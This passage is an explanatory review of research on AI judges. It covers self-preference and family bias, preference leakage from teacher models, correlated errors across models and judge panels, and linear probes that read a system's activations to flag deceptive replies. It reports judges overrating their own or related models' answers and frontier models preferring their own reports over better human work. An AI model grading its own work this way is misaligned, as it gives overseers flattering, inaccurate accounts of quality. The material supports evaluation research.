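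Much of the uncertainty comes from judges that respond to the order of the answers. In 55.4% of the pairs, the winner changed when the answers swapped places. Ordinary noise can't explain this, because a judge that picks the same favourite with probability p each time gives two different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, about what one would expect if it picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. Counting pairs whose winner changed as ties removes the effect of order, but also any favouritism in those pairs. On the pairs with a stable winner, the lift was 0.211. That figure is probably too high to apply generally, because selecting pairs by their verdicts gives some judges more weight than others.

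### The human check

Awuni and colleagues also asked people which answers were better. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs (the researchers had excluded a third annotator for careless work), and 248 of these pairs could be matched with verdicts from all four judges. In a statistical model of the verdicts, the coefficient for a judge sharing a family with the model it judged was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them. If the judges had favoured related models because their answers were better, one might expect the coefficient to shrink when the labels were added.

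This is weaker evidence than it looks, because controlling for the human labels could hardly have changed the result. All four judges graded the same answers, so an answer's quality was the same whether or not the judge was related to the model that wrote it. The design had therefore already separated the effect of family from that of quality, and a control for quality had nothing left to remove. The slight rise is also unsurprising, since adding a variable that predicts the outcome but is unrelated to the other variables usually raises their coefficients slightly in this kind of model.

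The design can't show whether the extra support is a mistake. A Qwen judge might detect a real merit in Qwen's answers that the other judges miss, perhaps because it has learned the same obscure fact. The human labels could help answer this if they were used differently, to check whether the extra votes go to answers that people also preferred. But the labels are noisy: the annotators' kappa was 0.48, and the panel of judges matched their agreed verdicts only 57% of the time.

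This method cannot detect a bias that all four judges share, because the bias raises b and is mistaken for strength. The corrected measure can show only that a judge treats related models differently from how other judges treat them.

### Familiarity

A judge can favour a related model even when it can't see the model's name. One explanation is that the text is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and text like its own is easier for it to predict. Awuni and colleagues measured this over the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25.

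Judges also tended to favour whichever answer they found more predictable. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a statistical model that already controlled for strength, style and length, the coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This means that sharing a family with the judge raised the odds of being favoured by about 12%, down from about 35%.

Awuni and colleagues rightly do not conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Suppose that a maker trained all its models on the same examples of good answers, which were full of bulleted lists. Its chatbots would write lists, and its judges would find lists predictable, but the judges would rate lists highly because the training rewarded them. Predictability would then account statistically for much of the preference without causing any of it. The percentage is also unreliable as a share,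 because coefficients in this kind of model can change when a variable is added even if the new variable explains none of the effect. To test whether familiarity causes the preference, an experiment would have to make the same answer more or less predictable to the judge without making it better or worse.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested where a judge's leaning comes from by creating the relationship between judge and model themselves. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small student model on each teacher's answers. For the students, they used versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B not yet trained to follow instructions, so that they brought as few habits as possible from other teachers. The teachers then judged the students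 against each other on two sets of open-ended questions.

The preference leakage score measures how much better a student model does when its own teacher is the judge, relative to its average under both judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. Ignoring ties, Gemini's student gains the same 20% under its own teacher, so the score for the pair is 20%.

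For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. But for GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

Like the corrected measure of family preference, this score keeps the student and changes the judge, so the student's quality can't explain it. But because one student's win is the other's loss, the score measures only how far two judges disagree about the same pair of students. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that GPT-4o and Llama have such similar preferences that each also favours the other's student. The second possibility fits the fact that both high-scoring pairs include Gemini. If it is right, a developer who trained on GPT-4o's text and then switched to a Llama judge to avoid bias would have gained very little. Awuni and colleagues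 cite earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, whether or not they are related.

Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the teacher and the judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students:

| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher was itself trained on the judge's text, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| The same, with the original prompts | 19.3% |
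| The judge is a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| The judge is a distant relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying for evaluators. In both, a student generated the training text for a new student, so the new one was never trained on the judge's own text. The habits still carried over almost intact. A developer who trains on text from a small open model may not know which larger model was used to train that one.

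Real training data is usually a mixture. Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's text with human writing or with text from various other models, so that the teacher supplied 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of a fixed total of 30,000 examples. The score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no clear threshold below which the problem went away.

The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when the student learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying the teacher's text, and −2.7% when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. This suggests that the judge responds to writing habits. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping their content, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly as large an effect.

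The judges favoured their own students' answers but did no better than guessing when asked to pick them out, even though a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Telling a judge to ignore which model wrote an answer would therefore probably do little to reduce this bias.

Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4's judgements against human labels, using cases in which people had compared an answer from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, with an answer from another model. GPT-4 wrongly chose its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other model. Rewording the judge's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points. GPT-4's errors favoured its students, but their relationship may not be the cause, since Vicuna's style might mislead any judge. Testing this would require an unrelated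 judge to grade the same cases.

### Poor judging that looks like favouritism

The strongest challenge to earlier findings concerns self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) observes that a judge can wrongly choose its own answer only when that answer is worse. On factual questions, this means the judge got the question wrong, so it is likely to be poor at judging any answer to it. It may therefore choose its own answer by mistake rather than out of favouritism.

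To separate the two explanations, they kept the question and the right answer but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's. Self-preference is the extra probability a judge gives its own wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers about 42.7%, a self-preference of 19.3 points. Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite pattern, giving its own wrong answers 18.7% and other models' about 31.3%.

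Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control and concluded that poor judging accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Half of the results lost statistical significance.

Individual judges can differ widely from the 89.6% average reduction. On the maths questions, the average reduction was almost 99%, but Qwen 2.5 72B kept 37% of its apparent preference, a result based on only 20 questions. That average includes judges whose preference reversed, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. The rule for choosing substitute answers also allows answers from models related to the judge. If a Qwen judge is lenient towards the mistakes of other Qwen models, that leniency becomes part of the baseline that the control subtracts.

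The control also reverses a finding about model size. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate it gets from "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of three strong models. When compared with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by only 2.1. The paper therefore recommends larger judges. But a judge that picked winners at random would give itself half the wins however bad its answers were, so if the gold judgments gave it 8%, it would appear to overrate itself by 42 points.

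The smallest Qwen seems to choose almost at random. When Roytburg and colleagues reused these data, it gave its own inferior answers a probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers almost the same. The versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters still favoured their own answers, by 9.2 and 11.9 points respectively. Larger judges are more accurate, but among these models they also had a real preference for their own answers, which the smallest did not.

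Gold judgments can also reveal when a model underrates its own answers. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, 2.2 points below the gold figure of 54.5%. Without the gold figure, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%. However, the gold judgments also come from models. In a check on 100 pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they disagreed with people on 26 pairs, and the gold win rate differed from people's by three points, more than Qwen's apparent underrating of itself.

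A version of this objection applies to family preference in the four-family study. A judge that can barely tell good answers from bad gives every family about 0.5. If the Yi judge were like that, it would give Yi about 0.5 while the other judges gave Yi 0.421, and the corrected measure would show a lift of 0.08 without any favouritism. A judge more skilled than the rest would also give more support to the strongest family. Qwen was the strongest family, and its judge was the least affected by order. Differences in the judges' skill might therefore explain much of the lift for Qwen and Yi.

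Differences in how well judges tell answers apart can't explain why the Gemma judge favours its own family. The other judges gave Gemma an average score of 0.459, below the 0.5 that would mean it wins as often as it loses, while the Gemma judge gave it 0.543. A judge that is worse at telling answers apart would move Gemma's score towards 0.5 but not past it, and a better one would move it further below 0.5.

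### Judges that mark themselves down

Human scores are a firmer reference than gold judgments from models. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to rate 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, then had the same models rate them. Their statistical model predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency and how closely the judge follows the human scores, with separate terms for the judge's own answers and for answers from related models.

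GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also overrated related models, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, most of all on faithfulness to the source. The effects were small, around 0.02 on average scores that mostly lay between 0.90 and 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02.

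The human scores control for answer quality imperfectly. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but because most ratings were high, agreement beyond chance was low. If a GPT model's answers have merits that GPT judges noticed and the annotators missed, the estimate of favouritism will include the credit the judges gave for those merits. The results still held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of judges from other model families, and when they removed the weakest models.

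Some newer models favour their own answers, and others are biased against them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers.

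The results ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat (0.741 − 0.434) to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.193 − 0.422). Thirteen of the 20 models could pick out a much better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four marked them down by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

The baseline can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It covers pairs of other models' answers taken in both directions, so every consistent choice counts once for the winner and once against the loser. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes are. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes short answers but, like many judges, prefers long ones, it would score well below zero even if it had no tendency to mark answers down for being its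 own. LongCat might likewise prefer a style that it happens to write in. Testing this would require unrelated judges to compare the same pairs, as in the four-family study.

The study also doesn't separate a judge's own answers from those of related models, so it doesn't show that any judge underrates related models. One of the two quality scorers is Google's Gemini, and two of the judges are also Google models, from the Gemma family. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the answers in pairs that include them are not equally good.

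Current frontier models also have this problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for anyone who lets a model decide whether its own report is good enough. The models may have favoured their own text, favoured text written by any AI, or failed to see what made the human work better. Having them compare the human work with an equally flawed report by an unrelated model would help to distinguish these explanations.

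### Which claims hold up

Some judges favour themselves even after both kinds of control, but the evidence does not show that language models do so in general. Larger Qwen 2.5 models preferred their own mistakes to other models' mistakes, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves higher scores than people's ratings justified. However, most of the raw effect in the repeated studies came from poor judging, and several capable judges favour other models over themselves. The effect also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B favoured itself by 23.3 points on the multiple-choice exam but showed no preference on the maths questions.

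The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is good for Gemma 2 and fairly good for the GPT and Claude models. It is weaker for Qwen and Yi, where differences in skill between judges could explain much of the apparent preference, and the two studies that tested Llama disagree. The evidence for preference leakage is stronger, because the researchers created the relationship themselves and the students' quality could not produce the score. But it has been shown only for a few teacher models from 2024, and one pair of them barely showed it.

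An evaluator has to measure how much a given judge favours a given relative, because they can't look it up. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend treating the judge's relatives as a separate group when using a small set of human labels to correct many of the judge's verdicts. If the judge misses more of a relative's failures than of other chatbots' failures, a correction based on unrelated chatbots makes the relative look better than it is, which is the same mistake as reusing an older chatbot's error rates.

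## Different models that make the same mistakes

A judge model from an unrelated maker can still pass too many of a system's errors, even if it isn't biased towards that system. Without an answer key, the judge relies on the answer it would have given, so it tends to pass false replies that match its own. It does this for every system, but the ones that share its mistakes benefit. In the earlier example, the judge shared the chatbot's mistakes and passed 120 of its 200 errors instead of 40.

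Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models existed.

### Separately written programs

Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

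Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. A carefully tested reference program supplied the correct outputs.

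Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. Some students remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 degrees, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results at limited precision. Each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson traced occurred at both universities.

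Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They gave the original specification to five coding systems, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

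Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different coding systems often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 87 of the 158 pairs in which both programs had some failures.

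Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for single programs would be 173. Voting easily corrects a fault in one program, since the other two outvote it, but it can't help when two of the three have the same fault. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

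### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why programs written in complete isolation should be expected to fail together. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out the argument in a few lines. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

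P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ, and so the overall failure rate, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise joint failures are more common than p².

Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.5 on 40% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails on 20% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 4% of inputs. The variance of θ adds 6 percentage points, so they fail together on 10%. When one program fails, the other fails half the time, because failures occur only on inputs where θ is 0.5.

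These two programs meet the earlier definition of independence, because they make errors independently on inputs of equal difficulty, but this does not help an evaluator much. If the system and the judge behaved like these programs on yes-or-no questions, the judge would accept half of the system's errors, even though the two had only the questions in common.

A later extension of the theory offers a way out. Different methods of writing programs may make different inputs hard, and the variance is then replaced by a covariance:

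P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

If the second program has trouble only with a different 40% of inputs, the two never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. So it helps to use scorers that have trouble with different cases. Using three programming languages in the 2026 experiment evidently did not achieve this.

### The same wrong answer

A judge that checks replies against its own answer accepts a wrong reply only if it made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option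 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Twenty models that rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

Unrelated models give the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to the second and 10% to the third, two unrelated models will match 54% of the time when both are wrong, compared with 33% if they picked at random. This matters for working out whether the models have a common origin, but it makes little difference to the evaluator, whose judge will pass the tempting answer whatever the reason for the match.

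Models from the same maker shared more errors, but accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. In a regression, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Having the same maker added 2 percentage points, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common maker added almost 7 points, a common architecture almost 8, and higher accuracy 5. Some similarities had no public explanation. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

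Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each maker as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. The error in the resulting score is

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where the model is right and the judge is wrong

The judge scored most weaker models too high because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It scored stronger models too low, as in the earlier example of a judge that reversed a ranking. Last year's best model would likewise score a new frontier model too low.

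### Similarity and scores

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They measured similarity with a variant of Cohen's kappa that defines chance agreement as the rate at which independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Without this correction, two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right.

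Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3 = 65.3% of questions if they were independent. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to every option, not just their first choices.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. They separately measured each judge's similarity to the models it graded, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation came from accuracy, since strong models resemble strong judges and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

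Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias" and compare it to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves, but the same result can occur without favouritism. If a judge checks each answer against its own, a model's score is the rate at which it agrees with the judge. Among equally accurate models, the one most similar to the judge therefore gets the highest score.

The study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

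Those models are now old, but newer ones also get the same questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other, or about 3% of each. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted only 0.1% and 0.5%, and the gap remained when the comparison included only one model per provider. An estimate based on the average pair can therefore badly understate how often every available judge is wrong at once.

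The evidence is less clear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But if an error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

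Studies can also disagree about which models make similar mistakes. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviation scores of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while those of the other models averaged 0.90. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the most similar errors of all 36 pairs, with a correlation of 0.60. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both may be right. An evaluator therefore can't assume that two models that err differently on one task will also do so on another.

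### Nine judges, or about two

Many evaluators use a panel of judges and take a vote, hoping that the judges' individual mistakes will cancel out. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, survey statisticians use the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be equally noisy. For nine judges with the earlier correlation of 0.391, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

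The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families. They decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, even allowing for people finding some pairs harder than others. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%.

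Unanimous verdicts were more accurate, but the judges were still wrong on 9.1% of the 319 pairs on which all nine agreed. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, reducing the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

The paper estimates that panels of people have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which probably overstates how independent people are. It builds each panel by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, so a "panel member" is a different person each time, and the estimate misses any habits that annotators share across items. The paper also uses the same 100 labels to define the right answer.

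The number of effective votes reflects how much the judges' errors overlap with each other, but an evaluator cares more about how much they overlap with the system's. Suppose the system's errors have a correlation of 0.391 with those of each judge. Averaging nine judges removes much of the error peculiar to each one and keeps the error they have in common, which they also share with the system. The correlation between the system's errors and the share of the panel that errs is then 0.391 × √2.18 = 0.58, where 2.18 is the number of effective votes. A panel may make fewer mistakes than its typical member, but a larger share of them will also be the system's mistakes.

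### Finding shared errors and reweighting judges

If an evaluator has an answer key, joint failures on easy questions are especially informative, because two unrelated models should rarely both miss a question that nearly every other model gets right. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, turn this into an index for each pair of models:

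index = average over questions of (1 − d) × (J − p₁p₂)

J is 1 if both models fail the question and 0 otherwise, d is the share of the other models that fail it, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' usual failure rates on questions of that difficulty. If both fail a question that 10% of other models fail, and each had a 10% chance of failing it, the question adds 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 to the sum. If all three figures are 80%, a shared failure adds only 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.07. A second index measures how often the two models pick the same wrong option, after allowing for how often other models pick it.

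The method can't detect a mistake that nearly all the models share, because the question will look hard. Among 18 models, it found many dependent pairs, including some whose models came from different families. Three of the models then served as judges. When the index between a judge and a model was higher, a smaller share of the answers the judge passed tended to be right. The rank correlations were about 0.5 on a second set of multiple-choice questions and 0.45 on maths problems.

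Shared errors may not explain all of this, because that share also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. About 90% of the answers it passes will be right if the model is right 80% of the time, but only about 70% if the model is right half the time. Weaker models also have more failures to share, which can raise both indices. A simpler measure, the rate at which two models match when both are wrong, doesn't grow with the number of failures, and it showed no significant link with the judges' errors.

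Kuai and colleagues also used the indices to reweight the three judges. Each judge's weight rises with its accuracy and falls with its dependence on the other judges and on the model under test. On new questions, the weighted vote was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a simple majority vote. But weighting by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so the adjustment for dependence added almost nothing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best stable reweighting method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost to correlation.

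Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Across three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the set, and this check could prove a minimum of 2% to 11%. The check fails when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because a consistent mistake looks the same as a right answer.

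### A different kind of judge

Models that write text might share errors because they all work in much the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined two judges that work differently, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no explanation. It compared them with three ordinary judge models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on essays, dialogues and other work that people had already graded.

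The test focused on the 84 errors each decision model was most confident about. The three ordinary judges gave 252 verdicts on Jev's 84 errors, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong grade. Because judges often give the same grades anyway, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each judge gave that wrong grade to other work with the same right grade. Based on those rates, they expected 50.3% of the verdicts to repeat Jev's wrong grade. For the Decider's errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong grade, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three makers repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

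Shared mistakes limit the benefit of combining cheap and expensive judges. The ordinary judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models, so an evaluator might have a decision model grade everything and pass only its uncertain cases to an ordinary judge. This did cut costs, but with the cheaper ordinary judges it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the cut-off for uncertainty was chosen in hindsight. The ordinary judges were mostly wrong on the same cases as Jev, and the Decider was often the best single judge.

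The two designs may be less separate than they look. The Decider started from a Qwen language model, and some of its training labels came from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the ordinary judges. Jev's training data are secret.

### Are the labels wrong?

When two models agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key may be wrong. This possibility matters more as models improve. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, so any two good models lose marks on all 30, and their errors on the other 970 are independent.

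| True error rate on the other 970 questions | Marked wrong, each model | Marked wrong together | Expected if independent | Apparent error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 418 | 185 | 175 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 78.5 | 32 | 6 | 0.36 |

The same 30 bad labels barely affect the weak models but produce a correlation of 0.36 among the strong ones, close to the figure for the nine judges, even though the strong models share no real errors. Some of the apparent rise in similarity with capability could therefore come from wrong answer keys. Having experts recheck the 22 questions that all 15 frontier models failed would take little work and help test this.

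Some of Rao and Callison-Burch's results are open to the same doubt. Where the work had several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters had disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the written criteria. Judges that apply the criteria literally would then all differ from the raters in the same way, and it is debatable whether that is an error.

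Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, however. On a collection of indisputable claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, the models' text verdicts still had an error correlation of 0.28. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people had agreed. The circle mistake in the programming experiment is also clearly a geometry error. A smaller group of failures in that experiment is less clear-cut, because the specification allowed two ways of comparing angles and the reference program had to use one of them.

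### Choosing a judge from another maker

Evaluators commonly avoid a judge from the system's own maker. This removes family preference, and it usually makes errors somewhat less alike:

| Study and measure | Same maker or family | Different makers or families |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, matching wrong answers on Helm (average accuracy) | 62% | 60% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
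| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims that both accept, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims that both accept, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The last two rows matter most to an evaluator, and they show a tiny benefit or none. Gorbett and colleagues took these verdicts from probes, not from the models' written answers, but the same arithmetic applies to any scorer. If the system and the judge each err on 20% of yes-or-no questions, the share they both get wrong is 0.04 + 0.16 × the correlation between their errors. That is 9.8% of questions at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. A judge from the system's own family that erred on only 15% of questions would also lower the share to about 8%, even at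 the higher correlation. Switching to a judge from another maker is therefore not worthwhile if the new judge is much less accurate, unless the old one also favours models from its own family.

Requiring every judge on a panel to come from a different maker doesn't help much. When *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The best judges tended to fail on the same items. In each of the three most similar pairs among the original nine, the two judges came from different makers.

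Individual pairs differ far more than these averages do. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across Gorbett and colleagues' pairs of models and sets of claims. An evaluator can't tell from the makers' names where a particular judge and system fall in that range. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system it grades, using questions with known answers.

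## Instruments that use the system's own internals

Some instruments share structure with the system on purpose, whereas an evaluator picks a judge from another maker to keep the two apart. A related instrument might detect something that doesn't show in the system's text. A probe reads the system's activations, and a self-report is the system's answer to a question about itself, such as "Did you lie?". An evaluator can also use a second copy of the system as the judge, but this is risky, as in the earlier example of a copy that marked every reply right.

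### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, usually thousands long. To use a linear probe, an evaluator runs the system on a conversation and copies the activations from one layer. For each token, the evaluator multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the score would be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The evaluator then averages the scores over the reply's tokens and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold.

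Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, sets the weights so that activations from replies labelled deceptive score high and activations from replies labelled honest score low. The evaluator then chooses a threshold, often the one at which the probe flags 1% of ordinary, harmless replies.

A probe uses the system's activations, and its weights work only with that system because the same position in another model's list of activations means something else. The labels, training cases and threshold can come from outside, so outsiders have more control over a probe than over a judge model, whose verdicts also depend on its earlier training.

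A probe for lies still depends on what the system has learned. If a chatbot has learned the wrong heating value for coal coke and repeats it, its activations may contain no sign that the statement is false, so the probe will probably pass it. That is the right result when an evaluator is looking for lies, but an evaluator measuring the rate of falsehoods would miss the errors that the system cannot recognise.

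### A deception probe and its tests

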